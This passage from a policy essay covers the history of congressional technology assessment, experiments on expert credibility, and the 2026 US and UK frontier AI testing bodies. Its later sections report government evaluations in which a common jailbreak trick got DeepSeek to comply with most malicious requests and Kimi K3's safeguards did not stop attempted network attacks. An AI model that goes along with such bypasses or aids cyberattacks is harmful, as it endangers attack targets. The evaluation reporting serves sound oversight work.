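GAO also does a lot of work required by law, including its annual review of the Missile Defense Agency. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. The bill that ended OTA gave GAO $374 million, according to Vote Smart's *Appropriations Bill FY96, Legislative Branch*. That was 17 times OTA's last full budget, but GAO still lost about a quarter of its funding over two years.

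| Agency | Who chooses its head | Main work | Who would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | A board of 12 legislators | Long studies for committees | A few committees |
| CBO | The leaders of the House and Senate | Cost estimates that the law requires | Anyone trying to pass a bill |
| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent | Audits and reviews, many required by law | Committees that oversee federal agencies |
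| CRS | The Librarian of Congress | Quick answers to questions | Every legislator's office |

CRS shows that an agency can also be safe without a duty like CBO's. In the early 2000s it answered about half a million questions a year, according to The New Atlantis. Any legislator could ask CRS a question, but only committees could ask OTA for a study. Most junior members had no contact with OTA, and many of the Republicans elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed.

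The clearest evidence for the value of required work comes from GAO. In 2025, after GAO had found that the Trump administration was illegally withholding money that Congress had approved, House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by 49 percent. Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general, wrote to the House that this would reduce his staff by 63 percent. In a passage Duffany quotes, he said GAO would stop all the studies that committees had requested, move those employees to work the law required, and cut back investment in its science and technology team. Dodaro was trying to alarm legislators, but his order of cuts is believable because he had little choice about it. In November 2025 Congress kept GAO's budget at about $812 million, the same as the year before.

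Required work protects an agency's existence better than it protects the agency's access to information. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of who had met with his energy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general had no standing to bring it, and GAO did not appeal. The law gave GAO a right to government records, but GAO could not enforce that right in this case.

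A legal duty also doesn't make anyone believe the results. Legislators use CBO's figures because the rules require it, and many of them complain about the figures. The duty's main benefit is that the assessor doesn't have to be liked. CBO and OTA both answered to many people in Congress and chose neutrality, as Bimber's theory predicts, but only CBO could count on support from people who were angry with it.

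### Who used OTA's reports

Two statistical studies have measured how much Congress needed OTA. Lewallen (2023), in *Expertise for emerging technology*, examined which committees had requested each report that OTA published from 1974 to 1995. Nearly every committee requested at least one, but a few in each house made most of the requests. These tended to be committees that legislators considered less prestigious, and their requests had little direct connection with the bills they were working on.

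Lewallen concluded that a report had symbolic value for whoever requested it. A committee chairman with an OTA study looked important enough to keep informed, and gained standing on science and technology. A study could only have this effect if other people respected OTA, so the finding is indirect evidence of OTA's good reputation, but poor evidence that its reports changed anyone's mind. The value to requesters also helps explain OTA's closure, since the members who requested reports most regularly were not the ones with the most power over the budget.

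Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), examined what committees did after they lost the office. They assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer. From 1990 to 1995 two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space and Technology, had requested 55 OTA reports. The Small Business Committee had requested one. If OTA mattered, the closure should have affected the two heavy users more than the rest, so the researchers calculated

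effect = change in the two heavy users − change in the other committees

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all committees equally. The share of the two committees' witnesses who came from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 percent relative to the other committees. It might have risen if the two committees had invited more outside scientists to replace the advice they had lost. These witnesses had made up 7.3 percent of the total, so the drop was at least 1.8 percentage points. It lasted for years, and the two groups of committees had not been diverging before 1995.

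Ban and colleagues think that OTA's staff had helped committees find and prepare expert witnesses. Packard had assumed that outside experts would replace OTA, but committees seem to have needed OTA partly to make use of them. Newt Gingrich, speaker of the House in 1995, later argued that members should simply talk to scientists directly. Ban and colleagues' study suggests that members talked to scientists less once OTA was gone.

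The result depends on only two committees, though, and anything else that happened to them in 1995 would look like an effect of the closure. Both got new Republican chairmen that year. Robert Walker, the chairman at Science, was already a critic of OTA's slow reports and may have preferred other kinds of witnesses. Congress also cut committee staffs across the House. The method allows for that if the cuts had the same effect everywhere, but technical hearings probably take more work to arrange, so the cuts may have reduced them more.

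Both studies measure use, which doesn't show whether Congress believed the experts. A committee can invite a physicist because it believes her or because it wants to antagonize the other party. Learning whether anyone believed OTA requires looking at individual decisions. In 1983 the office found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. Some businesses wanted to keep the tests, so some legislators presumably found the evidence convincing. The New Atlantis notes that most congressional staff surveyed called OTA's reports useful, but nobody knows how many people read them.

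### Parliamentary offices in Europe

OTA's last annual report listed Britain, Denmark, France and Germany among the countries that had copied or adapted its methods. Several of those countries' offices have outlasted OTA. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with donated money. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. The German parliament's office dates from 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and a group with a member from each party in parliament oversees its work. In France, legislators sit on the office and write its reports.

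Denmark's experience was more like OTA's. The Danish Board of Technology was famous abroad for its consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts on a subject such as genetically modified food and then wrote its own conclusions. The board advised parliament, but its annual grant came through the research ministry. Few Danish politicians would have needed the board's work to pass a law, and its good reputation did not protect the grant. The state ended the grant in the budget for 2012, and the board became a private foundation funded by commissioned projects.

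The European cases fit the idea that an assessor is safer when legislators need it for their ordinary work, but they are much weaker evidence for Bimber's theory of neutrality. In most European parliaments the government has a majority, so an assessment office has fewer independent masters than OTA had, and his theory predicts more pressure to take the government's side. Yet the British and German offices have good reputations for balance. Having overseers from several parties may be enough to keep an office balanced, even where one side usually wins the votes. These offices also seldom have to judge a program as expensive or politically important as SDI, so they have had less temptation to take sides.

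The Danish foundation survived and kept its staff's expertise and its methods, but it now depends on clients who decide which studies to commission. Such an office can operate for decades without ever studying the project a government least wants examined.

### Technology assessment inside GAO

Congress began giving OTA's old work to GAO in 2002, with a trial study of fingerprint and face recognition at the border. GAO completed 16 technology assessments by 2019, fewer than one a year. It then set up a science and technology team at Congress's direction and published nearly 40 more by September 2025, or about six a year.

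The team has two advantages that OTA lacked: it belongs to GAO, which is too large and useful to abolish as a symbolic gesture, and it can draw on auditors who already have access to the programs. But the team itself is less secure than GAO. CRS noted in 2020 that GAO's instructions to assess technology came only from the reports that accompany spending bills, not from a statute. Dodaro's letter then listed the team's work among the first things that would shrink. A future Congress could end technology assessment a second time without closing an agency, and few people outside would notice.

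This arrangement gives Bimber's account some support, because the team answers to as many masters as OTA did and is also neutral. It also suggests that a neutral assessor is most likely to survive within an organization that Congress also needs for other work.

Attempts to revive OTA have become more partisan. In 2018 the House rejected a plan to restart it with $2.5 million by 217 votes to 195, largely along party lines, as Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported. The next year the House approved $6 million, but the final law did not include the money. A House bill to modernize the office had 51 cosponsors in 2019, one of them a Republican. Its supporters reintroduced it in the next two Congresses with 31 cosponsors and then 11, all Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats and no Republicans signed a letter asking for $6 million. If one party revived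 OTA alone, the other would have little reason to protect it after the next change of power, however neutral its reports were.

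## Surveys and experiments on which experts are believed

Neutrality may have made people more willing to believe OTA's reports, even though it did not save the office. History can't settle this, but experiments can help. Researchers show many people the same finding, randomly vary what they are told about its source, and compare the reactions. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck must come from what people were told about the source.

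### Who paid for the research

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors care who pays for a drug trial (Darrow, 2012, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*). They invented three drugs and wrote summaries of trials of low, medium or high quality. Each summary listed a drug company as the funder, listed the government's National Institutes of Health, or didn't mention funding, which made 27 versions. The 269 physicians could tell good trials from bad ones, but at every level of quality they were less willing to believe and act on a trial that a company had funded.

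Kesselheim's team worried about this because they thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. But a summary doesn't include everything about a trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a similar experiment with general practitioners, cites evidence that company-funded trials reach positive conclusions more often and that some companies reported their results selectively. A doctor who knows this has good reason to discount a company's favorable result even when the methods look sound.

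Other doctors reacted less to such disclosures. The general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions changed little when they learned who had paid for it or that its authors had a conflict of interest. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug about equally reliable whether or not its summary disclosed industry funding, but they were more critical when the outcome was positive. This is a guess, but they may suspect company influence behind any positive result, even without a disclosure.

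These results give only mixed support to the prediction that people discount a source with a stake in the answer. They are still useful because the subjects, like many of the people who fought over SDI, were trained to read evidence. The comparison with missile defense is imperfect, though, because the government was the disinterested funder in Kesselheim's experiment but has a stake in a dispute over a Pentagon program.

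### When a scientist recommends a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked 1,235 Americans to read a short biography and one Facebook post by Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Wilson's credibility did not fall when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or made one specific recommendation. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that it fell only when he supported building new nuclear power plants.

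This is evidence against the strictest rule of neutrality, that an assessor should never recommend anything. Kotcher's team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. A co-author wrote more cautiously in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that Americans have "at least some tolerance" for it. The more cautious claim seems right, because the one post that hurt Wilson's credibility took a side in a public dispute. Missile defense in 1987 was also a public dispute, so the experiment doesn't show that the APS council's advice against early deployment was harmless.

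Wilson also faced no opponents in the experiment. Nobody read his post aloud at a hearing or used it to argue that his research was biased, as the Heritage Foundation did with the council's statement. A single Facebook post by a stranger can't show how much advocacy damages an assessor's credibility once opponents start to use it.

### Corrections from an unlikely source

Theories of expert advice predict that a statement is most persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested this on a false rumor that President Obama's 2010 health law required elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010 he showed 1,701 American adults one of several news stories, or no story. Some stories contained only the rumor, and others added a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, a group for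 older Americans. Two versions also quoted a politician, either a Democrat or a Republican, who rejected the rumor. Both men had helped write the law's real provision on end-of-life counseling.

The table gives the percentage of people who rejected the rumor. Attentive readers are those who passed two checks on whether they were following the instructions. The last column covers about 700 of these readers whom Berinsky interviewed again.

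| Story | Everyone | Attentive readers | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 57 | 57 |
| Rumor only | 45 | 46 | 43 |
| Rumor and nonpartisan correction | 57 | 60 | 51 |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54 | 60 | 53 |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58 | 69 | 58 |

The Republican, who was helping the other party's president, did best among attentive readers and was the most effective speaker for both Democrats and Republicans. That fits the theory better than the idea that people follow their own party. The wording of the quotes probably doesn't explain his advantage, since Berinsky later asked 1,354 other people to compare the two quotes and they found them equally strong. Adding the Democrat to the nonpartisan correction did not make it more effective, as the theory also predicts for a speaker who would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

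The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Among all readers, the three corrections worked about equally well. Even among attentive readers, a gap as large as the one between the Republican's and the Democrat's corrections would appear about one time in seven if the speaker's party made no difference. A week later, people who had read the Republican's correction rejected the rumor about as often as people who had read nothing.

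Such statements are also rare. Berinsky checked 52 evening news stories about the rumor and found that only 10 percent included a correction from a Republican. A program's own staff may likewise be slow to confirm an assessor's adverse finding.

### When the president changes but the science does not

Under both Trump and Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the same evidence to argue that farmers could safely spray citrus crops with antibiotics to fight a disease. For *Politics of Food*, Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) recruited 5,566 Democrats and showed most of them the agency's arguments. They told half of this group that the EPA had made the arguments under Trump, and the other half that it had made them under Biden.

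In the Biden group 28.6 percent wanted spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1 percent in the Trump group:

(28.6 − 21.1) ÷ 28.6 ≈ 26 percent less support

The Trump group also trusted the agency's evaluation less. When participants could share a $1 bonus with an organization that opposes the spraying, the Trump group gave 39.4 percent of it and the Biden group 34.3 percent. But a few days later the two groups valued a gift card for orange juice about equally, so the Trump group's lower trust did not seem to change what they would buy.

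The researchers did not tell these Democrats that Trump had interfered with the EPA's scientists, and his name alone made them more suspicious. The experiment therefore measures partisan distrust, which proven interference might make much worse. The researchers could not recruit enough Republicans to test how they would react to an agency under Biden. Fewer than three in ten Democrats supported the spraying even under their own president, so partisanship was not the biggest influence on the answers.

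Legal independence may do little to prevent this reaction. Burnitt and colleagues also searched television news transcripts from 2009 to 2024 for mentions of federal regulations. Broadcasters named the president's administration within the same 15 seconds in 40 percent of mentions involving executive agencies and 34 percent of those involving independent ones. With rates this close, viewers have little reason to notice the legal difference.

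People's politics can affect how independent they think an institution is. *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public* describes a survey of more than 5,600 Americans on the day of Trump's second inauguration. People who felt that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shared their politics rated it as much more independent than people who felt it did not, although both groups were rating the same bank with the same legal protections. Seeing the bank as independent could also make people feel closer to it.

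Polls about real agencies show larger partisan gaps than the experiments do. In a 2026 poll described in CIDRAP's *Poll reveals plunging trust in CDC guidance*, trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had fallen from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and risen from 63 to 67 percent among Republicans. Trust in public health may have begun to fall before the Trump administration, as a health department spokesman told Scientific American, but a general decline would not explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

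People seem to distinguish between an agency's scientists and the officials in charge of them. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trust in Career Scientists Higher Among Public Than CDC, NIH, FDA Leaders* reports a February 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans had confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies, but only 43 percent had confidence in the agencies' leaders. An assessor's findings may therefore keep some credibility under a distrusted political appointee, provided the public can tell what the career staff concluded.

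Removing an agency's head may also affect people with money at stake. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and called its data "rigged." Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, found that measures of economic policy uncertainty rose sharply afterward, and used the rise to estimate that trust in the bureau's figures is worth about $25 for every $1 of its budget. They call the estimate back-of-the-envelope, and other news that unsettled investors in the same days could have inflated it.

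### Whom people trust to test AI

Pollsters have recently asked Americans who should judge whether AI systems are safe. Independent experts usually come first, but the answers about government and companies depend heavily on the question.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey about who should test AI systems before release. The nonprofit Fathom asked 2,036 people whom they trusted to govern AI (*Insights Report 2025*, 2025). The advocacy group AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters whether government or companies should set safety standards and check that companies meet them (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether the government or one AI developer, Anthropic, was the better judge of whether a model was safe (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

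| Poll | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall: who should test? | 72 | 48 | 37 |
| Fathom: whom do you trust to govern AI? | 56 | 35 | 50 |
| AIPI: who should lead on standards? | Not offered | 62 | 24 |
| Verasight: who is the better judge of safety? | Not offered | 30 | 14 |

Fathom's respondents trusted companies more than the government, but the other three polls point the other way. A person could reasonably doubt that the government will write good AI rules and still prefer that companies not evaluate their own products. Many people also have no settled view. In Verasight's poll, 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation to choose. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, and the most common answer was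 "none of the above."

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a stronger method. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI, with features varied at random. People chose plans that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than plans that did the reverse. They preferred government control to company control by only about 3 points, and in Brazil people slightly preferred company control.

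Political ideology made no difference to these choices, which seems to conflict with the results on the EPA. One likely reason is that the imaginary plans did not name a president. In AIPI's poll, taken under a Republican president, 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported government testing of AI models. This 9-point gap may be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points. If the gap is real, it could reverse under a Democratic president.

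*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors by citing polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. But "independent expert" is an appealing phrase that doesn't specify who chooses and pays the expert. Many respondents might change their answer if they knew that the company being audited did both.

### Survey respondents and senators

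The subjects of these experiments usually read one short text, answered within minutes, and lost nothing by changing their minds. Senator Thye heard the evidence on AD-X2 at length and still doubted it, so the small effects in these studies could disappear among legislators, whose opinions matter most. But even small effects could matter a great deal, because persuading a few members can change the result of a close vote.

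The experimenters also made sure that everyone received the finding, so the studies provide little evidence about protections meant mainly to get a finding published. The studies did not test the prediction that people treat a missing report as bad news, so the support for it is still mainly theoretical.

A few studies come closer to testing the people who make decisions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs preferred government control of AI more strongly than everyone else did. In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz ran an experiment on Chilean politicians, who he argues should be more aware than ordinary citizens of which groups are trying to influence them. But he asked about interest groups, whose bias is well known, rather than experts who claim to be unbiased.

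The survey of congressional staff that The New Atlantis mentions is more relevant, but it measured whether staff found OTA's reports useful, and people can find a report useful when they already agree with it. A better test would be to show staff from both parties an adverse finding about a program their own member supports, and vary who appointed and paid the assessor.

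## Public bodies that assess frontier AI in 2026

Several governments now have bodies that assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain's AI Security Institute and a center in the US Commerce Department run their own tests on models. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models, and a panel of scientists can warn it of dangers. A United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report review the research.

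An adverse finding about a frontier model may force the company to delay or restrict a product. A government that is counting on AI for economic growth or military strength may also see the finding as a threat to its plans. All these public bodies are about three years old at most, so they have had little time to displease either companies or governments.

### The American center and its voluntary agreements

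The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It is part of NIST, where a commerce secretary forced out the director in 1953 over a battery additive. In June 2025 the current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that national security had long been a guise for "censorship and regulations." In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence."

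No statute sets out the center's duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its staff therefore have to keep the companies' goodwill while looking for faults in their products.

They need the goodwill because CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model. It relies on agreements, the first of which were with Anthropic and OpenAI. On May 5, 2026, it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that companies often supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it could do for someone who got past those safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen on classified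 systems. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests. On May 11 the Reuters reporter Rozen found that the Commerce Department had removed its week-old announcement of testing agreements from its website, but two people familiar with the center told the news site Transformer in July that testing was continuing.

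Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funds at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. That is still less than the $22 million OTA had when Congress closed it, even before adjusting for 30 years of inflation. Closing CAISI would be as easy a gesture as closing OTA was, although CAISI has supporters in both parties and in the industry. OpenAI asked the government in June to strengthen it, but OpenAI can refuse the center access and has not faced a damaging public report from it, which makes the endorsement weaker.

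### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department confirmed the change, and an official told Mitchell only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

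MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk.

It was reasonable to hesitate over Burns, because he would have overseen tests of his former employer, Anthropic, and its competitors. Any verdict that helped Anthropic would have looked suspicious. But officials with such conflicts usually step aside from particular cases, and the department has never said that this was its concern. If the Post is right, the problem was Anthropic's quarrel with the administration, and any later director would have reason to worry about how the White House might react to a finding in Anthropic's favor.

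Fall resigned in July after three months. The department confirmed that too, and one of its officials told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, which Mitchell quotes, called Fall the center's next director and praised his scientific leadership, but did not mention that the appointment was meant to be temporary. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later wrote in a letter that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall as well, but also that Fall had resigned. No named official has supported the claim that Fall was forced out.

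Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so in early November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

None of this broke a law, because no law covers the post. The president must tell Congress why he removes the Pentagon's testing director, but he does not have to explain to anyone why he replaces the head of CAISSI.

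### The reported order to stop publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause. A White House spokeswoman did not confirm or deny it, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

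Legislators from both parties took the report seriously. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked for the center to resume publishing "to the extent possible." He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He evidently thought the decision lay with the White House, not the Commerce Department. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify by September 1 the change of directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports.

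The center still publishes methods and findings about Chinese models, so the Associated Press's later report that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. It published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on July 17 and Kimi K3 on July 23. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. All three models on the list since July are Chinese. The list also includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training. In late November the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

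NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the center wrote with its British counterpart, contains a lot that a skeptical reader could check. It reports how the model did when told to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It also gives results from a test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

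| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |
| Browser flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The testers also acknowledged that the simulated network had no one defending it and that they could run only a few of their usual tests on Kimi K3. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

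Findings like these displease a Chinese company, but Chinese companies have no power over CAISI. The center published a much harsher report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST (2025) reported that when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Budd cited the center's work on DeepSeek as a reason to let it publish more. Criticizing a Chinese model wins an American assessor support in Washington, so we cannot tell from these reports whether the center would be free to criticize an American one.

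Even the reports on China seem to have become narrower. The DeepSeek evaluation found that the company's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the center to study such bias and publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complained that it had stopped doing so. The published summaries are consistent with his complaint. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, but lists no finding about propaganda.

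### The case for secrecy

The reported pause came as officials worried that people would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Attackers could learn from a public report which model to use and how much help to expect. If testers found a way around the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, publishing the method before the company fixed the problem would be reckless.

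This is a good reason to withhold methods and delay some results, but a weaker reason to stop all reports on a class of models. The Kimi K3 report described the offensive abilities of a model that anyone would soon be able to download. Someone could defend publishing it, because a developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers, and the people who might be attacked need a warning. The developer of a closed model can repair it quietly. But officials who only wanted to avoid embarrassing American companies would also have published the Chinese results and held back the American ones, so outsiders cannot tell which motive was at work.

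The theory of disclosure predicts they will suspect the worse one, because they know that the center has done dozens of evaluations and that officials decide case by case what to release.

### A shutdown without public evidence

The government came closest to an official finding against an American frontier model in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, and a related model, Mythos 5, to selected users. Within days, Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, and it shut off both models. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that officials feared prompts could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but that few specifics were known (*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*).

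CAISI's part in this is unclear. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the tests had little influence and attributes the outcome to a contest among the president's advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar struggle, in which Amazon took its worries about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing.

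The center's results might have supported the shutdown, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. Anthropic's critics could assume they supported it, and its defenders could assume the opposite. Many people had reason to suspect a political motive because the administration was already fighting with the company over military use, and publishing a test would have been the best way to answer that suspicion. Officials could fairly have kept the method for bypassing the safeguards secret. But once Anthropic had turned the models off, it would have been much safer to disclose how often the method worked and how this compared with other companies' models.

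### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters repeated the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been in April, around the time Burns lost the job.

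The Associated Press later reported, on November 8, that two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions, and no one has confirmed either story on the record. But The Information relied on current officials and the AP on former ones, so the two accounts probably come from different people, and both describe the center moving in the same direction. They don't establish that anyone in the White House has changed a finding.

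Being closer to the White House has real advantages for the center. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the move. The center has also been easy to overlook. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the center among the agencies developing it. Some people told the Associated Press that the center might get more attention and money if it were nearer the president. If the center's tests were ignored in June, the testers could reasonably want to be present next time.

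Nixon's science advisers had that kind of access, but it gave them no say over what the public heard. CAISSI's staff could also be drawn into rivalries unrelated to their tests. Axios reported in June that Cairncross and Bessent disagreed over how to respond to AI, so Bessent's allies may have less trust in staff who report to Cairncross.

The change would matter most for publication. A center in the Commerce Department can brief the White House every day and still publish under NIST's name. If the White House supervised the staff directly, its officials could also decide which findings to release. According to the Journal, they were already doing this in June.

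### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the reported pause on June 2, 2026. It contains little about CAISI. In the Federal Register text, the third section of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the lead on testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems), and the agency that defends civilian networks. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

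The procedure begins with a classified set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A model that reaches the agencies' threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run power grids or banks. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that none of this creates a license or any other mandatory approval.

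The order gives the NSA's director the final word, saying that he makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That sentence comes right after the instruction to determine the threshold, so the phrase could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both and objects that one official then sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

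There are good reasons to rely on the NSA. Few organizations know as much about cyberattacks, and developers cannot train their models on the questions in a secret benchmark. Budd, who wanted CAISSI to publish again, also praised the NSA's expertise and asked for the two to work together.

The double role is still a serious weakness, because outsiders can't see whether the standard changes. When Boeing's supersonic airliner failed to meet its specifications, the aviation agency eased them, and Richard Garwin could tell Congress so because he had seen both versions. Nobody outside a small group of cleared officials could do that here. The NSA also has its own interests. Mitchell cites a report that it was using Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, while Hegseth was calling the company a risk. The NSA may want early access to powerful models, which it gets by declaring them covered,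 but it may also want a useful model to stay available. These interests conflict, and there is no evidence that either has affected a decision. But a developer who disagrees with the NSA has no independent body to ask.

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, although the worries behind the publishing pause reportedly included biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order doesn't define a covered model and relies on existing agency funds.

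The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House finalized it in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). A company can read its own copy, but legislators and the public cannot check whether the company does what it agreed to do. That check matters more because the framework is voluntary and public embarrassment may be the only penalty for ignoring it.

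It may not feel entirely voluntary to the companies either. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic less than two weeks after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Developers that saw this have a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the framework says. The government may get better access as a result, but that access would depend on developers' fear of what an official might do, and they might not fear a later official as much.

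### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the American one, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department. Parliament has not passed a law creating it, protecting its director or giving it a right to see any company's model.

UK AISI's formal powers are therefore about as weak as CAISSI's, but it has far more money. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding, counting the loan, and more than three times its staff. The two funding estimates are close, since $80 million is a little over five times the $15 million that CAISSI has with the loan.

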